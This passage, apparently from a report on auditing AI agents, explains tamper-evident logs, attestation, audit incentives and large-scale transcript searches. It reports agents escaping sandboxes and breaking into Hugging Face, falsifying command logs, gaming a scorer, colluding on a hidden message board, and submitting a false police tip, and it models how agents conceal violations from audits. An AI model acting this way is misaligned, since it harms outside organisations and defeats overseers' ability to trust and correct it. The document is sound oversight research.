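The customer may also want to know that today's log still contains everything from last week's. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had three records, and the shop now publishes a root for seven. The shop supplies a consistency proof made up of four hashes: one for records 1 and 2 together, one for record 3, one for record 4, and one for records 5 to 7 together. The auditor combines the first two hashes to compute the old root and all four to compute the new one. If the results match the saved and published roots,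 the auditor knows that the first three records are unchanged without having to read them.

A dishonest shop could still keep two versions of the log and show one to customers and the other to its auditor. Each version would pass every check on its own. Customers and the auditor can detect the fraud by comparing the roots they received, because the shop cannot produce a consistency proof between the two versions. Crosby and Wallach write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing," so they have clients pass each signed root to auditors immediately and assume that at least one auditor is honest.

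Certificate Transparency uses these trees in its public logs of the certificates that identify websites to browsers (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs?*, cryptography mailing list post).

A tamper-evident log can still allow personal data to be deleted. The shop can put only the hash of a customer's photograph in the tree and store the photograph elsewhere. If it deletes the photograph after six months, the tree still verifies. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) encrypt the contents of each record so that an operator can make them unreadable by destroying keys. They leave open whether this satisfies European data protection law, since the remaining details may still identify a person.

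### Who holds the latest hash and who writes the record

The shop could include the current root in every refund confirmation. Thousands of customers would then hold copies that the shop could not recall. Companies that distrust each other could also record the latest hash of each other's logs in their own logs, as Schneier and Kelsey suggest.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several more formal arrangements. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for audits inside one company. Two companies that have agreed on an auditor can use a timestamping service or a shared public log. If the parties have not agreed on an auditor, the operator can publish its roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers copy. Publishing one root per 100 records would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 records on a cheaper network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum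 itself. For the shop's 50,000 records a day, that is about $1.15 or $3,440 a day. An intruder can still rewrite records made since the last published root, so publishing less often saves money but leaves more records exposed.

The same team edited and deleted records at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final record because, in this design, each record stores the hash of the one before it, and no later record held the final one's hash. Adding Merkle trees exposed all ten of each. Neither method exposed a second, internally valid version of the log until the team compared it with published Merkle roots.

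Holding the hash outside the shop is of little use if the agent can influence what the log contains, because a hash chain preserves a false entry just as it would a true one. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke out of their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) cites an independent investigation which found that some agents had developed ways to make a record of computer commands show actions other than those taken.

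A component outside the agent's permissions should therefore write the record. In the shop, that could be the program that carries out tool calls. It would write each request to a separate machine before acting on it, using an account that can only add records and that the agent cannot use. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), a mathematical study of the same incident, sets the strict requirement that nothing an agent discovers should let it reach the record.

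People need a similar separation, so an employee who manages the refund agent should not also manage its log. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites US government security controls that call for separating duties and protecting audit information from unauthorised changes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) works through the example of an agent that processes invoices. It argues that an operator with access to the machine could rewrite the log without an internal audit detecting it, but that an outside firm that demands inclusion or consistency proofs would detect any rewrite.

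### What tamper evidence costs

The full system in *Agent Flight Recorder* takes a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per record, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Preparing the root for publication takes about 30 milliseconds after each batch of 100 records, though a live system could do this in the background. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports 22 microseconds per record with a hash chain and 0.24 without, a 93-fold increase that is still tiny compared with the time a model call takes. *CascadeLedger* (2026) reports a median of 0.41 milliseconds per request for the layer that links records by hash.

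At 48 microseconds per record, a refund task with ten records takes about half a millisecond longer, in a job that lasts several seconds. Six months of records at 512 bytes each would fill about 4.7 gigabytes. Running more tasks raises the storage cost more than the delay. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that a million runs a day, each with a thousand records of that size, would produce about half a terabyte daily. It finds that most of the delay in an audited system comes from scanning content and having other models check it.

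### What a valid log leaves open

A log that passes every check may still be missing events. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not guarantee a complete log, because an action that bypasses it leaves no record. Ordinary software faults can also lose records. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports that a log silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. If records vanish before the recorder hashes them, the chain over the remaining records is still valid. The shop can look for gaps by comparing its log with a source it does not control. If the payment company's statement for a day lists 4,120 refunds and the log contains 4,115, five are missing.

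Tamper evidence does not make a recorded input true. If a system logs the tracking entry for the wrong parcel, a hash chain makes later changes to that entry detectable, just as it would for the right one.

The software that writes the log may produce false records. Sokolov (2026) explains in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that a signature shows which key signed a record but not what software was using the key. An operator could swap in a cheaper model and keep producing properly signed records that name the approved one. Sokolov compares such records to an aircraft crew's logbook, in contrast to a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and independent investigators open.

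### Records signed by hardware

Hardware attestation is meant to make tampering with the software or its records detectable. A security chip hashes each piece of software as the computer loads it and signs the results with a key that the chip holds. An outside verifier compares the signed hashes with those of the approved software. To tie a particular record to this evidence, Sokolov has the chip also sign the hash of the agent's recorded outcome and a fresh random number from the verifier.

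In a small test, the verifier accepted a valid record, flagged a changed code that represented a different model, and rejected an old signature and a forged outcome. The test simulated the chip in software and used an invented record, so it shows that the procedure works but not that real hardware would resist an attacker.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, ran an agent behind a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs and outputs. A real hardware-protected environment at Amazon signed a statement that this exact guardrail had processed each reply. Verification caught all 210 simulated attacks, which altered the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the reply. Running inside the protected environment made the guardrails and replies 25% to 38% slower, and each signed statement added a tenth of a second. The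 hourly cost rose from about one cent to 19 cents.

The experiment also shows that a genuine signature can be weak evidence of safety. One of the guardrails found only 54% of the unsafe content in a test set, so many replies could be unsafe even with a valid proof that the guardrail ran. The model ran on an outside company's servers, and the proof covered the program that called the model but not the model's weights.

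*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the same idea to safety test results, so that a regulator could check which model produced a score. Its prototype was slow and expensive, and even with suitable graphics chips, tests are expected to take about five times as long as normal. Each of these schemes also requires people to trust the hardware vendor. *Attestable Audits* suggests running the same test on several vendors' hardware, but then a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could leak the model.

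### When the agent expects an audit

An agent may behave differently if it knows about audits. The economists Gans and Holden model an agent that chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised action, it also chooses how much effort to spend hiding it. The company behind the agent commits in advance to a rate of random audits and writes the penalty into the agent's training objective. The agent understands the odds correctly and takes the option with the highest expected reward.

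To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a violation is worth 10 points to the agent and the penalty for detection is also 10. An audit finds an unconcealed violation 90% of the time, but the agent can cut this to 10% by giving up 4 points to conceal it.

| Share of tasks audited | Payoff from open violation | Payoff from concealed violation | Chance of detection under the better option |
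|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2 | 5.8 | 18% |
| 80% | 2.8 | 5.2 | 8% |

When the company audits four times as many tasks, concealing the violation becomes worthwhile for this agent, and the chance of catching the agent falls by more than half. An agent that gains only 4 points from the violation would break the rule at the lower audit rate and obey it at the higher one. Gans and Holden prove more generally that stronger auditing deters some violations and leads agents that still violate to conceal more. A company that catches fewer violations after increasing its audits therefore cannot conclude from the drop alone that its agents behave better.

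Rare audits can still deter every agent in the model if the penalty is large enough. The audit rate multiplied by the penalty must be at least

(gain − cost of concealment) / chance that an audit finds the violation

for every level of concealment the agent could choose. In the example, this is about 11 for an open violation and 60 for a concealed one. With a penalty of 10, even auditing every task would not be enough. With a penalty of 6,000, auditing 1% of tasks would do. Fines on people cannot exceed what they own, but a company that writes an agent's objective faces no such limit.

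The calculation fails if the agent can spend 4 points to erase the evidence completely. The agent then keeps 6 points whatever the penalty, because the chance of detection is zero. This gives an incentive-based reason to keep records out of the agent's reach. The other options are to make erasure use up more points than the violation earns, or to reduce the gain from violating, for example by giving credit for stopping.

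Keeping secret which tasks will be audited also matters. Suppose an agent loses one point by finding out whether a task will be audited and gains 10 by breaking the rules. It can then break them only on unaudited tasks, and will come out ahead on average unless the company audits at least 90% of tasks. A larger penalty makes no difference, because the agent avoids it.

Applying the model to the July incident, Gans and Holden conclude that evidence of the main violation survived the agents' observed attempts to alter it. One weakness was that the company had set its grader in advance, which made the grader worth learning about. The other was that the agents expected to lose at most their credit for the task. Many were tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and losing credit could not deter an agent that would have earned none by stopping.

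Gans and Holden's model is theoretical, and they did not measure how any agent responds to audits. Its most doubtful assumption is that a penalty of 6,000 points in the training objective produces an agent that acts as if it could lose 6,000 points. Training shapes behaviour less exactly than that, and they acknowledge that a nominal penalty need not change which action an agent prefers. They also note that an AI agent may give up nothing by concealing its actions when it uses the company's own computers. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* describes a further problem with rare audits. Agents that watch others attack for days without consequence would come to expect less risk, so audits would deter them less unless the company sometimes catches a violation where other agents can see it.

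## Searching very large logs for rare events

A company with 10 million intact transcripts still has to find the few in which an agent did something it should not have. At five minutes per transcript, one person would need more than 400 years of full-time work to read them all. Developers therefore search in stages, with each stage passing a smaller set of transcripts to a slower, more careful reader.

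### How the search narrows

Suppose the supplier of the furniture shop's refund agent runs similar agents for many other shops and has 10 million refund transcripts. It wants to find every case where the payment tool refused a payment and the agent then paid the money some other way.

The search starts with a filter made of keywords or fixed rules, which might pick out every transcript in which a successful payment follows a blocked one. The filter takes almost no compute per transcript and gives the same answer every time. But it misses whatever its designer did not foresee, such as an agent that asks an employee in another department to make the payment by hand.

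A language model then reads the transcripts that pass the filter. Its instructions, often called a rubric, describe the behaviour in ordinary words and explain how to treat borderline cases. The model returns a verdict and the passages that support it. If a transcript has 20,000 tokens and the model costs a dollar per million tokens, reading one transcript costs two cents. Reading all 10 million would cost $200,000, but only $4,000 if the filter removes 98% of them first. People read what the model flags and decide what happened.

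OpenAI uses a longer version of this funnel to monitor its models during training. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the process starts with activation probes, which check a model's internal activity for patterns. Reviewer models then examine the reasoning and tool calls, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether to alert a person.

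A search can miss a real case at any stage. According to The Indian Express, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has listed ways in which a monitor that checks an agent's actions one by one can fail. The action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, or evade detection, or a human reviewer may wrongly clear it. A search of old logs can fail in the same ways, and the losses compound. If each of these four failures removes 5% of the real cases remaining at that point, the search finds about 81% of them.

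A search can't find events that are missing from the log. In November 2025, OpenAI split one of its services into smaller ones and misconfigured one of them, so some audit-log events for its business platform disappeared. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and the company had no alert for a drop in event volume. It learned of the gap from a customer in February 2026.

### Tools for reading transcripts

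The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes two open-source tools, Inspect and Scout. Inspect runs tests and saves a transcript of each run. Scout searches those transcripts with scanners, which can be text patterns or questions for a model, and can compare a scanner's results with human labels for the same transcripts. Docent, made by the research lab Transluce, uses a model to summarise agents' transcripts and search them for behaviour the user describes in plain language. It cites the passages that support each finding, so the user can check it without rereading the whole transcript.

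Anthropic introduced Clio in December 2024 for cases where nobody yet knows what to search for. A model summarises each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries, and a model names the groups. To protect privacy, Clio drops groups that are too small, so it is a poor tool for finding a single incident. It can, however, reveal patterns across conversations. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam from similar prompts, although no individual conversation broke the company's rules.

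Anthropic also tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, and Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. That figure applies to broad topics, not rare events, for which overall agreement with human readers is nearly meaningless. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a workaround, a model that never flags anything will agree with human readers 99.9% of the time. Recall (the share of real cases the model finds) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless transcripts it flags) are more informative.

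Both figures depend on the human labels being right. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A team that scored its monitor against those reviewers' labels would have counted the correct warnings as errors.

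### Why most flags are false

Suppose that 10 of the supplier's 10 million transcripts contain a real workaround, and that a model checks every transcript with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. It finds 9 of the 10 real cases but also flags about 10,000 harmless transcripts, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 is real.

In general, if *p* is the share of transcripts that contain the behaviour, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

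share of flags that are real = *p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is one in a million, so the false-positive rate *f* dominates the result. For half the flags to be real, *f* would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million. Even measuring a rate that low would be hard, because the team would need millions of transcripts that it already knew to be harmless.

A second pass over only the flagged transcripts makes the problem manageable. Suppose this pass uses a more expensive model with a more detailed rubric, and has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate on those transcripts.

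| Stage | Transcripts read | Real cases flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10,000,000 | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Second model | about 10,009 | 8.1 on average | about 100 | 7.5% |

With the second model, people have about 108 transcripts to read, which takes nine hours at five minutes each instead of 834. Overall recall falls to 81%, because the second model rejects some real cases and cannot recover the one that the first model missed.

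The calculation assumes that the second model can tell apart transcripts that the first could not. If both are the same model with similar instructions, they will probably make many of the same mistakes. If half the false flags get through the second stage, people will have to read about 5,000 transcripts.

It therefore makes sense for early stages to flag generously. If the first model flagged 2% of harmless transcripts to reach 99% recall, it would pass on about 200,000 transcripts. The second model would reduce these to about 2,000, which would take people 167 hours to read, and overall recall would rise to 89%. The supplier has to decide whether finding, on average, 0.8 more of the ten cases is worth another 158 hours. It almost certainly is when the cases are break-ins to other organisations' computers, though it may not be when they are refunds.

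### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By July 24 the company had identified three incidents, across six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. The prompts described the tests as simulations with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

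The review missed a fourth incident. In its later assessment, Anthropic explains that it wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to do the searching. The agent overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR's planned independent investigation, and discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have revealed this incident, because the relevant transcript was not among them.

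Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, as well as many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and sub-agent logs. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then read. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

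Even the second stage of such a search has a base-rate problem. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Claude would have flagged about 9,200 harmless transcripts among the 9.2 million. The first stage can miss incidents, because a transcript with no visible sign of internet access would never have reached Claude. The result also covers only serious cases. In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, most of them less dramatic than a break-in.

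### What finding four out of four proves

The wider search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but four cases are too few to show that its recall was close to 100%. If the true recall were *r* and the cases were independent, the chance of finding all four would be *r*⁴, which is about 5% when *r* is 47%. The result therefore supports, at 95% confidence, only the claim that recall was about 47% or higher.

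| Known cases, all found | Recall supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% or more |
| 10 | 74% or more |
| 29 | 90% or more |
| 59 | 95% or more |

The four incidents were also far from independent. All happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside company, with the same kind of mistake in the setup. If any search able to find one would find them all, they count as a single case, and one success out of one supports only the claim that recall is at least 5%. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the wider search, and it searched for signs of internet access, which all four had in common.

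The search found no new incidents, which counts in Anthropic's favour. If there had been two more serious incidents, exactly as easy to find as the four known ones, the chance of the search finding all four and neither of the others would be at most 2.2%, whatever its recall. The search is therefore decent evidence against further incidents that closely resemble the known ones. It is much weaker evidence against incidents that look different, which earlier searches were most likely to miss.

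### Better ways to measure recall

The supplier of the refund agents could write, say, 50 realistic transcripts in which an agent works around a blocked payment, and mix them into the logs without telling the people who run the search. If the search finds 45, the estimated recall is 90%, and the supplier can be 95% confident that the true recall is at least about 80% for cases like these. The supplier should plant the transcripts in the storage systems before anyone decides which files to search. Transcripts added later would not expose a mistake like Anthropic's in July, when the search never reached the right files.

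Planted cases cover only what their writers think of, so it is useful to test on real incidents too. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one incident, and OpenAI built the system after learning from that incident.

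When Anthropic replayed its incidents, its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. A separate set of monitors, which read the models' visible reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the output of each tool call on its own, they were much more likely to treat it as evidence of a real system. A search could therefore use two models, one that reads the agent's reasoning and one that reads only its actions and their results, and send any disagreement to a person. Planted cases should include some in which the agent gives a plausible excuse.

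The supplier can also check a random sample of the transcripts that the search did not flag. This doesn't require guessing what the missed cases look like, and it works well for common failures. If people read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 contains the behaviour. This is of little use for rare events, because 10 million unflagged transcripts could still contain about 10,000 missed cases. If only one of the 10 million contains the behaviour, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.03% chance of including it.

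Reviewers can find more cases with the same effort by reading mainly transcripts that scored just below the threshold for a flag, along with a smaller sample of the rest. To estimate how many cases remain unfound, a second team can search the same logs by a different method. Suppose the first team finds 20 cases, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's cases, so its 15 cases are probably about half of the total. This suggests 30 cases, of which the teams have found 25. The estimate will be too low if both methods favour the same easy cases.

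### OpenAI's 50 petabytes

OpenAI's review is larger and less complete. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data, has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, and expects the work to take months. The company puts the cost at more than $500,000 a day, according to The Indian Express. It is using AI to help search the data and plans to add computing power as it refines the process.

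Even this budget requires a funnel, as a rough calculation shows. If all 50 petabytes were text, they would hold about 12.5 quadrillion tokens. At ten cents per million tokens, a cheap rate, having a model read everything once would cost $1.25 billion, or almost seven years of spending at $500,000 a day. Much of the text is probably repeated input, so removing duplicates before the search could greatly reduce the cost.

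OpenAI also had to decide which findings to tell other organisations about. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* says the company notifies an organisation if a model may have bypassed its security controls or made its service less available, or if misaligned behaviour harmed its website in another way. The last category includes what OpenAI calls "agent spam", in which models leave material on other people's sites that somebody has to clean up. An Axios report cited in thezvi's *What Also Happened* says OpenAI and Anthropic are together examining tens of thousands of possible security incidents. With that many, the slowest stage may well be having people check each finding and contact its victims.

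The number of incidents a review finds does not show how often they occur. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that when OpenAI published six other cases of concerning behaviour in September, it warned that they did not reflect how often its models misbehave. In one of the cases, the company had found 27 instances of a model altering the summaries it used to continue its own work. Without a measured recall for the search, that count is only a minimum. The true number would be about 30 if recall was 90%, and about 57 if it was 47%.

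### How long detection took

| Event in 2026 | Date | Developer found it | Developer gave notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28, after 72 days | October 7, 9 days later |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | August 11, after 54 days | September 10, 30 days later |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | from April | July 24 | July 27, 3 days later |

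In the Philadelphia case, Claude submitted a false tip through a police site about unsolved murders, which would have been hard to find by searching for break-ins. Claude was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in the site's form. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. In the log, the false tip would have looked like any other completed form. The police site marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators. The department called the two-month delay in finding and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

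In the Australian case, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained access to non-public files. OpenAI found the activity on August 11, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent the month before it gave notice "validating and investigating the facts". The company then emailed a public mailbox. It later apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

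Most flags in a large search are false, and a false alarm wastes the recipient's time, so there is a case for checking before giving notice. But the recipient's evidence may be deleted in the meantime. If a website keeps its access logs for 60 days, a notice sent after 84 days, as in the Medicare case, arrives after the records of the visit are gone. A short early warning asking the organisation to preserve its logs would take little effort, and the full account could follow.

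Developers cannot rely on affected organisations to report intrusions. The two that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. Jose and Thomas report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (2026) that Australia's investigation will also examine why the government's systems missed the breach. Outside researchers sometimes find traces instead. Transluce reported in September that agents had apparently tried and failed to hack a Canadian government website in May and June, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack* (2026). Transluce could not confidently link the attempts to OpenAI, although they were consistent with activity it had attributed to the company's agents. OpenAI's transcripts might show whether its agents were responsible.

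Early detection helps only if someone acts on it. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that in late May, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an internal OpenAI team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. Monitoring had become much faster by September 20, when an agent in training got around its network restrictions. Mediafax reports that the system flagged it in about 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but that the run continued for about two and a half hours.

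OpenAI later analyzed that incident and found similar cases that its monitoring had rated as less serious than they were. Some assessments had treated an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that it had not reached the outside world, although its requests had gone out. A rubric for this kind of search should therefore include separate questions about the attempt and its result.

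### Sampling live traffic

Companies that can't afford to have a model read every transcript often read a random sample. Anthropic acknowledged in August that, before the July incidents, it watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.

Sampling works well for common behaviour. If the refund agent is rude in 2% of conversations, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 examples, which is enough to estimate the rate and see what provokes the rudeness. Sampling works much less well for rare events. A 1% sample of the supplier's 10 million transcripts has less than a 10% chance of including even one of the ten real workarounds. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the supplier would have to read 26% of the transcripts. If there were only one workaround, it would have to read 95% of them.

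The supplier can do better by sampling according to risk. It might review every transcript in which a tool refused a request, every payment above $500, and 1% of the rest. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that monitoring should treat it as a warning sign when an agent tries another way after a refusal. The supplier still needs the 1% because its idea of risk may be wrong, as it would have been if it had considered filling in a web form harmless. OpenAI goes further and now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its most advanced models, along with its staff's use of its coding agent.

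Reading every transcript one at a time can still miss behaviour spread over several of them. Arora says current monitors tend to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, as well as coordination visible only across a group of agents. He says that about 700 agents worked together in the Hugging Face breach and that none looked suspicious individually. Random sampling makes such behaviour even easier to miss. If two agents exchange messages and the supplier samples 1% of transcripts independently, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reading both sides of the exchange. The supplier should instead sample whole tasks, using the trace identifiers that link an agent's records to those of its sub-agents. Agents that communicate through an outside website share no trace identifier, so the supplier would also have to group transcripts by the sites and files the agents used.

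## Reconstructing an incident and finding its cause

Once investigators have found the relevant records, they have to establish the order of events and work out which of them affected the outcome. They could do both unusually well after an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

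The car's software had logged the objects its sensors detected, the classification and predicted path of each object, and the car's own plan. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used this log to build a timeline of the last seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | not in the car's path | none |
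| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown object | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between stationary and the next lane | none |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's path | plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path | holds off braking for one second |
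| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | fully in the car's path | sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | operator takes the wheel |

Two rules in the software explain why the car did not brake. First, whenever an object's classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when it predicted a path, so it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was walking steadily across the road. Second, when the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision.

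The log also has the numbers needed to estimate how much the first rule mattered. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from the collision point. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared but had to build up to that gradually, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. At 1.2 seconds, when the software first predicted a collision, the car had about 22 metres left and needed at least 27. A correct prediction 1.4 seconds earlier would have let it stop in time.

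Uber had supplied these data, so the NTSB compared them with recordings from the control modules that Volvo had built into the car. The two sources agreed on how the car moved. Investigators relied on Uber's log for the classifications.

A camera facing the operator showed that she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds before the crash, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and said that failings in Uber's safety management contributed. Uber could have reviewed the recordings of its operators but rarely did. It had also designed the car so that Volvo's emergency braking switched off during tests. Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, using 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement and assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided the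 pedestrian in 17 versions and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three.

The log was enough to reconstruct the incident because the software passed named results from one stage to the next under rules that engineers could read. The sensors mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle, and investigators could trace what followed without having to explain why. An agent built on a language model has no comparable record of the steps between its input and its output, apart from its visible reasoning.

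### What METR and Redwood had to work with

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 left much more evidence, which was much less organised. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had shared an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

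Their explanation starts with faulty tests. Many of the agents had a cybersecurity task that was impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject improper solutions, although OpenAI had not set it up to do that. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The evidence for this account consisted of 1.2 million message board entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full visible reasoning. At first OpenAI provided only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Transcripts selected this way can show how the attack proceeded, but not how many agents saw the message board and stayed out, because the search would have missed them. OpenAI later added 1,196 transcripts,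 some of them duplicates, which it selected because the agents had used the board. These can support an estimate like METR's that over 90% of the 533 agents already on the board quickly joined the attack.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not recover within the available time and computing power. The investigators estimated these times and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. The estimates are good enough to show that messages peaked on July 11. But they may not show which of two agents acted first, and that can matter when one agent appears to have given the other an idea.

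To estimate how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board, but most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, so the set contained only a little over 90% of it. A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. For example, if the investigators had traced 92 messages, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 85% to 96%. Sampling messages also gives more weight to agents that post more, so an agent that only read the board could be missing without affecting the estimate.

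The investigators found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, that agents had falsified entries showing what they had done. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to recognise. But 7% is a minimum, because their search missed some falsified entries they already knew about, and more skilful falsification would have been harder to find. The message board might also have changed, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it before OpenAI copied it on July 20. METR considers significant changes unlikely but could not rule them out. Storing a hash of the board elsewhere each day would have limited the doubt to messages posted since the last hash.

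AI agents did most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, models could process all of them in about 16 minutes at the speed OpenAI eventually allowed. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. One agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to notice some of these errors.

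The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the reading agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have detected them. A second reading by another company's model would have reduced this risk, but it would have required giving OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor's model.

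### Who decides what investigators may see and publish

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed with METR and Redwood on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and remedies were adequate. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly.

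The investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and it limited the public version to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and spent roughly $400,000 of credit. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

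CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports a wider concern among researchers and evaluators that AI companies have too much influence over independent reviews, because they restrict publication and control access to sensitive information. The OpenAI terms allowed the company to do both. To its credit, OpenAI twice invited the investigators back after they raised questions about gaps in the data, and they got the fuller set of transcripts on the last of those visits. But a company that wanted to hide something could have used the same terms to do so.

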